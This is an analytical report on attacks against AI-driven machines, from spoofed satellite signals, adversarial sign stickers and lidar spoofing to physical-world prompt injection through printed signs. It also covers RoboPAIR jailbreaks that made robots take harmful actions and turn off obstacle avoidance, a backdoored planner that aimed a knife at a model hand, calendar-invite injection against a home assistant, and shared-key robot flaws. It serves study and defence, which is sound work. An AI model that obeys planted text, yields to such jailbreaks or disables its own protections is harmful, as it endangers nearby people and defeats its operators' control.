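Satellite positioning relies on timing as well. A receiver calculates its distance to each of several satellites from the travel time of their signals, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes a distance by about 30 centimetres. The signals are faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations and give the receiver a false position. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven machines, warns that a false position can lead to unsafe navigation or a collision if nothing detects and contains the error.

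A position error of as little as 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, may take a car out of its lane, according to an analysis cited in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary satellite positions can be wrong by more than that without any attack, so a self-driving car shouldn't depend on them alone to stay in its lane.

### Altered traffic signs

The best-known attack on a camera used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) caused a model to misclassify the sign in 100 per cent of laboratory images and 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving vehicle. The model classified it as a speed limit sign, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

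That model was a classifier, which only has to name the sign in a picture. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection within months. Eykholt and others then adapted their method to detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

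Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four of five cars (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which one they left out. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign with a sticker meant to hide the sign from the car. They designed the stickers using three published attack methods and two public AI models.

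Only one of the cars recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model. The team tried each combination three times. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two. Both successful combinations targeted the stop sign function of the same car, and one used the detector version of Eykholt's method.

The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer attacks in the original papers. Each sticker worked on all three runs or on none, so it may fool every car of the vulnerable model and no others. The overall rate is therefore not the chance that any given car will miss an altered sign. Three failed runs also don't show that an attack is ineffective, because one that works 63 per cent of the time will still fail three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

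Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars stored a sign and its position after detecting it, and kept both until they passed the place where it had stood. This may explain some of the failures. In the test, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Because a single detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, an attacker needs to succeed only once to invent a sign, but throughout the approach to hide a real one.

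The team put this into formulas. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and suppose the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *p*:

chance of hiding a sign = *p*ᵐ

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3.1 per cent of the time and invents a false one 96.9 per cent of the time. With full access to the model under attack, Wang and colleagues used the adapted Eykholt method to hide a stop sign in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but they calculated a success rate of only 6.6 per cent against a car that stores signs.

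But this memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the car that missed stop signs had it.

### Eight frames out of ten

A carmaker can also require several frames to agree before the car acts. Suppose a car responds to a sign only if it appears in at least 8 of 10 consecutive frames, and an attacker can make a false sign appear in each frame with probability *p*. If the frames are independent, the chance of success is the sum of the chances of exactly 8, 9 and 10 false frames:

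45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

This gives 56/1,024, or about 5 per cent, for *p* = 0.5 and about 93 per cent for *p* = 0.9, so the rule protects well against an unreliable attack but very little against a reliable one.

The same rule makes it easier to hide a real sign, since the attacker only has to spoil three frames out of ten. A car that acts on a single frame, as one with a sign memory nearly does, has the opposite weakness:

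| Frames that must show the sign | Inventing, 50% per frame | Hiding, 50% per frame | Inventing, 90% per frame | Hiding, 90% per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | over 99.9% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 62.3% | 37.7% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Any 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 34.9% |

When the attack works in half the frames, the chance of inventing an object and the chance of hiding one add up to 100 per cent at any threshold. Changing the threshold therefore makes one error less likely and the other more likely. To reduce both, the carmaker needs a model that is harder to fool in each frame.

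Successive frames from a real camera are not independent. At 20 frames a second, ten frames take half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. The sunlight, the viewing angle and the sticker hardly change, so a pattern that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next. The attack's success also depends on distance. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the adapted Eykholt method hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

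An attacker can benefit greatly if successes cluster in some approaches. Suppose the light is favourable in half of all approaches, so that the attack works in 90 per cent of frames, and unfavourable in the other half, so that it works in 10 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, but the chance of making the car detect a sign that isn't there under the 8-of-10 rule rises from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. We therefore can't predict much about what a car will do from the success rate per frame unless we also know how the successes are spread.

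### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Sato and colleagues found no earlier lidar attack on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h. In 2025 they presented tests on a private road at up to 60 km/h. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof while a roadside device, up to 110 metres away, aimed false pulses at the sensor to try to hide a pedestrian standing next to the lane.

At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the car's braking distance, excluding reaction time. If the car's software took half a second to respond, the car would travel another 8 metres before braking.

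Some newer lidars vary the spacing of their pulses to recognise their own reflections. The team adapted its attack to one of these. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian 100 per cent of the time until the car was 40 metres away. Between 20 and 30 metres, the rate fell to 50 per cent. But the detection software missed the pedestrian 51 per cent of the time at that distance even without an attack, so that result doesn't show that the attack had any effect there.

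A person was driving the car in these tests, so false lidar data could not change its course. The team therefore repeated the attacks on a small experimental vehicle driven by the open-source system Autoware.ai. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h during the removal attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that existed only in the lidar data and stayed there until the attack ended. The vehicle had an older lidar without the newer protections, and the researchers couldn't test a self-driving vehicle at high speed.

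Attacks on lidar positioning have also improved. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata et al., 2025) caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a lane, in three widely used positioning programs. The real-world demonstration used a robot with a lidar rather than a car. Earlier attacks worked mainly in bare surroundings, where a lidar has few walls and corners to line up, but this one worked in urban and indoor settings with plenty of both. The attacker needs one roadside device and must know the vehicle's route and type of lidar.

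The same paper proposes a defence that needs no new hardware. The vehicle compares the movement calculated from its lidar with the movement measured by its inertial and wheel sensors, which the laser can't affect. If the two differ too much, the vehicle ignores the lidar and estimates its position from the other sensors until the attack ends. Nagata and colleagues report that this detects the false positions with over 90 per cent accuracy. These estimates become less accurate over time, so they suit a vehicle passing a single device better than one under attack for its whole journey.

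### From a wrong reading to a wrong manoeuvre

Wang and colleagues judged success by what appeared on the dashboard. In the cars they tested, a driver could still see the stop sign and brake. A driverless car lacks that backup, but other software processes its detections before the car acts on them. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused over 70 per cent misdetection had no effect on a complete driving system that included tracking, planning and control. It also cites work in which patches on the road surface caused cars with automatic lane centring to leave their lane before a driver could react.

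*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how a sensor error must pass through the rest of a vehicle's system for an attack to cause harm. False pulses that hide an obstacle from the lidar cause a collision only if the car gives the lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attack is sustained and takes effect at close range. A success rate measured at the sensor therefore shows how often an attack would cause harm only if all these conditions are met.

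Systems that go straight from sensor data to a path, as PilotNet does, have fewer steps where a sensing error could disappear. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against such planners, using recorded drives. With a patch in view, one planner left too little time before a possible collision in 22.8 per cent of cases, up from 4.9 per cent. The patches mostly led to frontal collisions and never made the planners leave the road or drive the wrong way. On one recorded drive the collision rate doubled from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, but these figures are one sixth and one third, so the difference could be a single collision. Recorded drives also can't show how a car would respond to the results of its first mistake.

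*Beyond Crash* (2026) comes closest to showing that an attacker can fully steer a vehicle. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays patches that make it turn or continue as the attacker wishes. The attacking car estimates the victim's position from its own satellite position, then adjusts where it drives and which patch it shows. In a simulator, this brought the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. Both cars obeyed traffic lights and stop signs on the way, so a safety check that looks only for dangerous movements would have had little to flag. The physical tests used a small model car called a DonkeyCar. A full-size car with a map and a set destination might detect that it was on the wrong road.

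### Sensor fusion and the need to be there

Many self-driving cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, which engineers call sensor fusion. An attacker who deceives one sensor still has to deal with the others. How much this helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can deceive only the lidar. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, the attacker can stop it with a fake obstacle but can't hide a pedestrian whom the camera detects. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, a fake one in the lidar data won't stop it, but hiding a pedestrian from the lidar is enough to keep it from braking.

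Sato and colleagues consider sensor fusion useful but far from enough. An attacker could use several devices at once, and since the lidars on a car rarely scan the same area, deceiving one of them may be enough. Researchers have also found attacks on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and Sato and colleagues cite a 2021 study of objects that both camera and lidar miss. Still, the experimental vehicle in their test relied on lidar to detect obstacles, so its collision doesn't show that a car with several kinds of working sensors would also have crashed.

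A car may have no other source to check its camera against when it reads a traffic sign. Lidar and radar are poor at reading what is printed on a sign, and a map doesn't show a sign installed too recently to be on it. Wang and colleagues found sign recognition in 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, and for 12 of those they found no evidence that it used anything besides the camera.

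Another objection is that the attacker has to be near the vehicle. Someone at the roadside could also throw a rock or steal the stop sign, and can't reach 3,000 cars at once, as an intruder in the update server could. This objection is fair for laser attacks. Sato and colleagues' equipment cost about $13,700, including laboratory instruments and a laptop, and their device targets one lidar at a time on a straight, flat road.

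That argument is less convincing for printed objects, which stay in place after the attacker leaves. If 1,000 cars a day pass a sign altered with a cheap sticker and 5 per cent of them misread it, the sticker affects 50 cars a day. Somebody will probably report a missing stop sign, because it misleads human drivers too, but people will go on obeying one with odd stickers on it and may not report it. Lidar attacks don't always need a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors, but tested them on the road only at low speed in clear, dry weather.

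An attacker may only need to make a car stop unsafely. Hiding a pedestrian takes a sustained attack, but Sato and colleagues note that false points in a few frames may be enough to cause hard braking. On a motorway, the car behind may not stop in time. They recommend that cars detect the irregular pattern that jamming leaves in lidar data and slow down, as human drivers should when they can't see well. Slowing down would make a collision with a hidden obstacle less severe, but it would also let anyone with a suitable laser slow traffic.

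Carmakers have to solve part of this problem even if nobody ever attacks their cars. As Feng and colleagues observe, a chance reflection can cause the same failure as an attacker's laser pulse. But the attacker can time the pulse for a dangerous moment, such as when a car is rounding a bend with a lorry behind it.

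## What changes when a language model turns words into movement?

An attacker can mislead a robot run by a language model with only a message that the model will read and act on, like the false aisle sign in the warehouse, and doesn't need a laser or sticker. Depending on the robot, the message could be a sign, a spoken request or the title of a calendar invitation.

### From words to movement

Engineers connect language models to machinery in two main ways. In the first, the model is a planner. It receives the instruction, a picture or description of the scene, and a list of the robot's skills, such as driving to a place or lifting a load. It writes a plan or a short program that uses these skills, and separate control software carries out each step. If the pallet truck had a planner, it might turn "take the pallets to the cold store" into four steps: drive to bay 2, lift the pallets, drive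 to the cold store, and set them down.

The second design is the vision-language-action model, which outputs the movements themselves. It often produces them in action chunks, short series of movements that the robot carries out in one go.

Engineers can add a check on a planner's output before anything moves, because the plan exists in words or code. A vision-language-action model may produce nothing to inspect except the movements, and small errors in them can add up. Suppose an attack shifts each movement of a robot arm one millimetre to the left, and the model produces ten movements a second. No single movement looks wrong, but after ten seconds the arm is ten centimetres off, unless the model uses its camera images to correct the drift.

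Neither design reliably separates information from instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe how a model that accepts both pictures and text produces its output:

output = *f*ₗ( *f*ᵥ(image), *f*ₜ(text) )

Here *f*ᵥ turns the image into numbers, *f*ₜ turns the operator's text into numbers of the same kind, and the language model *f*ₗ combines the two and writes a response. The words on a sign enter through the image and the operator's words through the text, but no step checks who wrote what or who may give orders. The CAN bus in a car similarly doesn't check who sent a message. Developers can train a model to give the operator priority, but this only makes the model less likely to obey strangers. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI has acknowledged that developers can probably never rule out such attacks completely.

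A robot can't ignore all the text around it either. Drivers have to obey a road worker who holds up a sign, and Burbano and colleagues mention videos of self-driving cars that struggled to do this. But even a harmless sentence can be the wrong one to obey. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the robot needs to know both what a piece of text means and what it is allowed to change.

### Signs that redirect drones and cars

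Burbano and colleagues tested signs on three systems. The first chooses a roof for a drone's emergency landing. The second, CloudTrack, helps a drone find a particular car by using a model to check whether each candidate matches a description. The third, DriveLM, uses a model to answer a series of questions about pictures from six cameras on a car and then to choose what the car should do. The team ran each system with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

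The attacker in these tests can't access the vehicle or its software. He can query the same model and knows the standing instructions that the vehicle's maker gave it, but he can't see its internal parameters. He first has another language model propose wordings for a sign and keeps the ones that work. A search program then tries combinations of wording and colour, concentrating on the most successful, until it finds a sign that works across many pictures.

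Each figure in the table is the share of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The team had not used these pictures to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identifying a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

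InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when the picture contained no sign, so its figures overstate the effect of the attack. In the driving task, it would have chosen correctly in about 67 per cent of pictures without a sign. Assuming that the sign never corrected a mistake, it changed the answer in about 27 per cent of those pictures, compared with about 82 per cent for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the signs work better on GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, a more capable model won't necessarily be safer.

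How much skill an attacker needs depends on the task. When GPT-4o was choosing a roof, a well-worded sign in plain colours worked 25.5 per cent of the time, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.8 per cent. In the police car task, plain signs already worked 86.5 per cent of the time. A sign designed for one picture of the roofs worked 84 per cent of the time on that picture but 48 per cent on others, so an attacker who doesn't know the drone's exact viewpoint does better with a more general sign.

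In one simulated test, a drone acted on a language model's answers as it flew towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when a sign on the debris-covered roof said it was safe, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs.

The team also tried printed signs on a small robotic car with a second vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 4 per cent of cases without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the blocking vehicle, and 93 per cent with a sign to one side. For InternVL the figures were 17, 54 and 42 per cent. The paper defines success as a collision, but the evaluation it describes uses photographs from the car's camera, so these percentages seem to be rates of commands to go ahead, not of crashes. One of GPT-4o's explanations said that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then gave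 the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe.

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives success rates of 95.5 per cent for tracking, 81.8 per cent for driving and 68.1 per cent for drone landing. The driving figure matches the paper's results. For tracking, the paper's introduction also gives 95.5 per cent, but its tables show no more than 92.5. Its main landing result is 72.8 per cent. The differences may come from an earlier version of the paper. DriveLM only answered questions about still photographs, although The Decoder's headline says a self-driving car was hijacked.

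### Talking a robot into it

The attacker can also talk to the robot directly, through the channel meant for its user. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program that automates the search for such requests.

RoboPAIR has one language model write a request and send it to the robot's model. A second model scores how far the response complies, and a third scores whether the robot could run the resulting code. The first model uses the scores to revise the request, for up to ten rounds. PAIR, an earlier program for chatbots, didn't check the code and often got the robot's model to write about a harmful action or call functions the robot didn't have.

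The team tested three systems. Dolphins is a driving model from Nvidia whose internal parameters are public. The Jackal is a wheeled robot to which researchers had added a GPT-4o planner. The Go2 is a robot dog that Unitree sells with a voice mode, apparently based on GPT-3.5. The team chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each action five times with every method.

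| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Follow-up with fewer details | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Fixed template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

In *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, Choi reports a 100 per cent success rate against all three systems. This agrees with the last row, but the columns measure different things. Dolphins received short video clips, and an attack succeeded if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan, though no car moved. An attack on the Go2 counted only if the robot physically carried out the action. Even if the attempts were independent, 35 successes in 35 attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 92 per cent.

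After a robot had refused a harmful request, the researchers could usually get the same movements without RoboPAIR by asking again and leaving out the harmful purpose. Robey and colleagues explain that this works because a robot's action is harmful only in context. Walking forward one metre is safe in an empty corridor but dangerous if a toddler is in the way. A chatbot can often recognise a harmful request from its wording, but the words "walk forward" don't show whether the movement is dangerous. Feng and colleagues make the same point about filters that check only text, which don't test whether a movement is safe for a particular machine in a particular place.

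In a later *Science Robotics* article, *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need several layers of protection that take the situation into account. The University of Pennsylvania GRASP Lab's account of that article, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), describes efforts to align AI with human values as "falling dangerously short" in robots. The 2024 experiments support this for the systems tested. As one response, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, propose software that checks a plan before the robot acts on it.

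A jailbreak may not widen the attack surface much if the attacker can already control the robot. The researchers sent their requests to the Go2 through Unitree's phone app, and anyone with that access can already make the robot walk. Jailbreaks matter more when strangers are supposed to talk to the robot. For example, Choi mentions that Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot can act as a tour guide using ChatGPT. A museum visitor may ask such a robot questions but shouldn't be able to make it run into people.

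The functions available to the Go2's model also included a switch for obstacle avoidance, one of the robot's own protections. The researchers got the model to turn obstacle avoidance off, and the robot would then collide with whatever was in its path. A protection that the model can turn off doesn't meet the requirement that something downstream stop a harmful movement.

### A backdoor in the planner

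An attacker can also compromise the planner before anyone uses it. *MuTRAP* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor in a planner by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples), without retraining the whole model. Without the trigger that activates the backdoor, the planner still completes its tasks at a high rate, so a buyer who tests only ordinary tasks will probably find nothing wrong.

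Channel 24, a Ukrainian news outlet, reported on the demonstration, which the team presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. The researchers asked a mobile robot to bring an apple to a cutting board and slice it. The normal plan has five steps: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, pick up the knife, and slice the apple. When the request contained the trigger, the compromised planner changed the last step to cutting a hand. The robot put the apple on the board next to a model hand, took a plastic knife and aimed it at the hand.

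The robot really moved, so this is strong evidence that a planted plan can control a robot's arm. It doesn't show how often the attack would succeed in other kitchens or with other robots. As with VillainNet, the attacker has to tamper with the model before someone includes the trigger in a request. The attacker might choose a trigger word that users will eventually say themselves.

The plan in this demonstration was readable, so anyone who looked at the fifth step would have seen the problem. Liu and colleagues also describe backdoors in vision-language-action models that alter the movements without producing a plan. Others are designed to persist when a buyer trains the model further.

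### Calendar text and household devices

An attacker may need only the victim's email address to target a home assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers attacked Google's assistant, which runs on its Gemini model and can operate devices through Google Home. They wrote a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for operating the lights and a motorised window.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes how such an attack works. The attacker shares the event with the victim, and nothing happens until the victim asks the assistant about upcoming appointments. The assistant then retrieves the event and adds its title to the same text as the victim's question. If the model treats the title as an instruction, it can call the tools the victim has given it. The attack can fail, because the assistant may not retrieve that event. In the household version, the planted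 text also told the assistant to wait for an ordinary reply from the user before acting, so the victim might not connect the movement with the invitation.

This attack did less damage than a collision would, but it needed much less access than the others. The attacker didn't have to be near the house, speak to the assistant or alter the model, and the target was a product in ordinary use. The window's motor is an actuator, and a thief might well want the window open. The attack depends on the assistant having access to both the calendar and the window.

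Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran a much larger test of agent hijacking as a public competition with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. The targets were software agents, and no machinery was involved. Such a competition can show how readily models follow planted instructions, but not what happens after a robot's collision sensors and speed limits take effect.

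Attackers can improve their chance of success by trying repeatedly, and sending ten invitations takes hardly more effort than sending one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model, followed planted instructions at least once in over 30 per cent of test cases when the attacker had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have only about a 3.5 per cent chance of success.

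### Where researchers have looked

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and similar agents and 61 records of defences, up to August 2026. The table shows how many involve each of their twelve attack surfaces.

| Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
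| Signs and other meaningful things in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state | 4 | 8 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |

The columns add up to 149 and 157 because most records count under more than one surface. Burbano and colleagues' signs, for example, appear under the scene, the sensors and task planning, although the attack enters through the scene. The table therefore doesn't show how many attacks begin at each surface. The high count for actions, code and tools includes jailbreaks that entered through a user's instruction and later produced harmful code.

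Defences cluster near the end of the chain, where a program can block a movement whatever caused it. Liu and colleagues consider this sensible but insufficient. Checking each movement won't reveal that somebody has planted a false note in the robot's memory, and a check that stops the robot too often makes it useless.

Liu and colleagues warn that such counts don't measure risk, and the calendar attack shows why. It would fall under context and memory, the category with the fewest attack records, yet it worked against a product that people have at home. Sensors have 29 records partly because vision-language-action models are a popular subject and attacks on their image inputs are easy to measure. These models account for 25 of the 58 attack records, although CHAI, RoboPAIR, MuTRAP and the calendar attack all targeted models that write an answer, a plan or a command.

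### From the laboratory to a deployed machine

The models in the driving tests drove poorly even without an attack. In the test with the small car, InternVL wrongly commanded the car to go ahead in 17.4 per cent of cases when there was no sign. If a car queried the model once a second and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong command within ten seconds would be 85 per cent. For GPT-4o, with an error rate of 4.3 per cent, it would be 35 per cent. Errors in successive pictures are not independent, but no carmaker could sell a car that relied on such a model alone. A carmaker would have to use a better model or add software to catch its mistakes, and that software might also catch some attacks.

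The simulated landings are better evidence, because the drone landed correctly every time when there was no sign. Still, Liu and colleagues note that simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and the behaviour of safety stops. A real drone might have a sensor that detects debris on a roof and prevents a landing, whatever the model outputs.

An attacker can jailbreak a robot with little access to its language model. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, considers attacks like RoboPAIR limited because they take a lot of computation and significant access to the target. This is true of the attack on Dolphins, where the attacker had full access. But the Go2's model was closed, and Robey and colleagues got its standing instructions by asking the robot for them. They then searched for jailbreaks on their own computers, using OpenAI's public service, and read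 the results to the robot. An attacker who buys one robot can prepare in the same way for every other robot of the same type.

The risk depends largely on what the manufacturer lets the model decide. Burbano and colleagues write that commercial autonomous vehicles allow the use of such general-purpose models, but the source they cite describes PX4, an open-source autopilot used mainly in drones. PX4's ability to take commands from a language model doesn't show that any carmaker lets one decide when to brake, and none of these experiments used a commercial self-driving car. The Go2 is better evidence, since Unitree sold it with a language model that could make it walk. In a car, a language model might only describe an unusual scene to the driving software. A false sign could then only lead the model to give that software bad advice, which is also all an attacker could do with a remote assistant's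 stolen login.

An attack can also look more or less successful in a model's text than in the resulting movement. Liu and colleagues propose measuring, on the same set of tasks, how often the plan serves the attacker's goal and how often the physical outcome is what the attacker wanted. Dividing the second rate by the first shows roughly what share of bad plans lead to bad outcomes. Text results can also understate the risk. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes models that refuse a command in words but still produce the program that carries it out, so a test that counted only the refusal would miss the attack.

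We can't calculate this ratio for Burbano and colleagues' landing signs because the two tests used different scenes and simulators. GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 71 per cent of new pictures, and the simulated drone landed on the wrong roof in 92 per cent of flights. The higher figure for flights therefore doesn't show that attacks succeed more often in movement than in words. Liu and colleagues recommend testing attacks first in a simulator, then through real sensors, and finally on a real robot that acts on its own observations, at low speed, with soft obstacles and an independent emergency stop.

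## Does the AI add the risk, or do ordinary software and connectivity?

Robey and colleagues used prompts to make the Go2 robot dog take harmful actions, but anyone within Bluetooth range could also take it over without using its language model. Cases like this support the objection that people blame AI for weaknesses that connected devices have had for decades, such as shared keys, open services and missing logins. Another objection is that attackers can also deceive, bribe or threaten the driver or plant operator an agent replaces, so an owner who installs one may only be exchanging one attack surface for another.

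### Ways into a robot that bypass its AI

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the Bluetooth weakness, known as UniPwn, in September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains how it works. Unitree's robots receive their owner's Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. The messages are encrypted, but all the robots use the same keys, which Makris had already published. Anyone with the keys can pass the login check and hide a command in the Wi-Fi details, and the robot runs it with full administrator rights.

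The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree derives the software for all its models from one code base, according to the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). A remote-controlled toy with the same set-up software would have the same flaw.

Makris and Finisterre call the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and infect them. The attack they published only reboots a robot, and IEEE Spectrum doesn't report any spread. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), records that Unitree indicated in July 2025 that a fix might take years. Nine days after the public disclosure, the company said it had completed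 most of the fixes.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) examined the G1 more closely. The robot encrypts its configuration files in two layers. Every G1 uses the same key for the outer layer, so anyone who extracts the key from one robot can remove that layer on all of them. The researchers only partly broke the inner layer. The robot also sent data on its battery, joints and software to two outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner.

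The team saw audio and video streams inside the robot but couldn't confirm that they left the robot. A figure caption in *Hacking Embodied AI*, by the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, nevertheless describes the G1 as transmitting both.

Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors consider the G1's protections the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists it as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their own findings about shared keys. If they are right about the rest of the industry, many robots with less AI than the G1 are easier to break into.

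An attacker who takes over a robot can also move it without using its AI. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Darknavy. After about a minute, a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Darknavy's researchers explained that a hacker first takes control remotely and then activates the motors directly.

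### Thirty-eight flaws in three consumer robots

The largest recent collection of such flaws comes from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026), which has the same main title as the earlier G1 assessment, describes tests of a robotic lawnmower from Hookii, a powered exoskeleton from Hypershell and a window-cleaning robot from HOBOT. The team used its own AI hacking tool, CAI, with people guiding it. CAI was given only each product's name and had to find the ways in.

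The study lists 38 flaws, which fall roughly into these groups (some could go in more than one):

| Kind of weakness | Lawnmower | Exoskeleton | Window cleaner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or weak access checks | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| Shared, default or exposed credentials | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Unprotected updates or outdated software | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Unencrypted or poorly protected messages | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
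| Data protection failures | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **9** | **12** | **17** | **38** |

All 38 flaws could exist in a machine without an AI model. On the lawnmower, a debugging service gave full control to anyone on the same network. The researchers then found credentials on the mower that were the same for every Hookii robot, and used them to connect to the company's message server. The server's administrator account still had its default password. Through that account, they listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. The only AI involved was the attackers' own, and the attack surface widened because one server gave access to many machines.

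The window cleaner accepted 16 commands from the researchers without a login, including commands to its motors. They conclude that somebody nearby could switch off the suction while it was hanging on a window. Their range of about 70 metres comes from the radio module's data sheet. They found 177 commands in the exoskeleton's phone app, some of which control the motors that move the wearer's legs. They also suspected an error that could reverse a motor setting, but didn't confirm it with a working attack.

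The total of 38 is somewhat generous because it includes two findings about data protection law, two flaws the team found only by reading code, one it inferred from a chip's usual settings, and one it saw once and couldn't reproduce. Without these, 32 remain. The team rated their severity itself and didn't request identifiers for them in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because it thinks the catalogue does little to get products fixed.

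Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. The paper argues that robots need AI-based defences and that the company's product, the Robot Immune System, should develop in that direction. But the paper's findings support cheaper remedies first, such as a different password for each robot and signed updates.

Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive, who co-wrote the study, tested robots long before they used language models. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that in 2017 he and Cesar Cerrudo found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in more than a dozen robots, including industrial arms. They found network services without logins, unencrypted communications and unsigned updates. IOActive considers the kinds of vulnerability in the 2026 study identical to those found in 2017.

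This is the best historical evidence for the objection that the flaws are old, although the two samples contained different robots. Researchers also choose which robots to test, and Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable.

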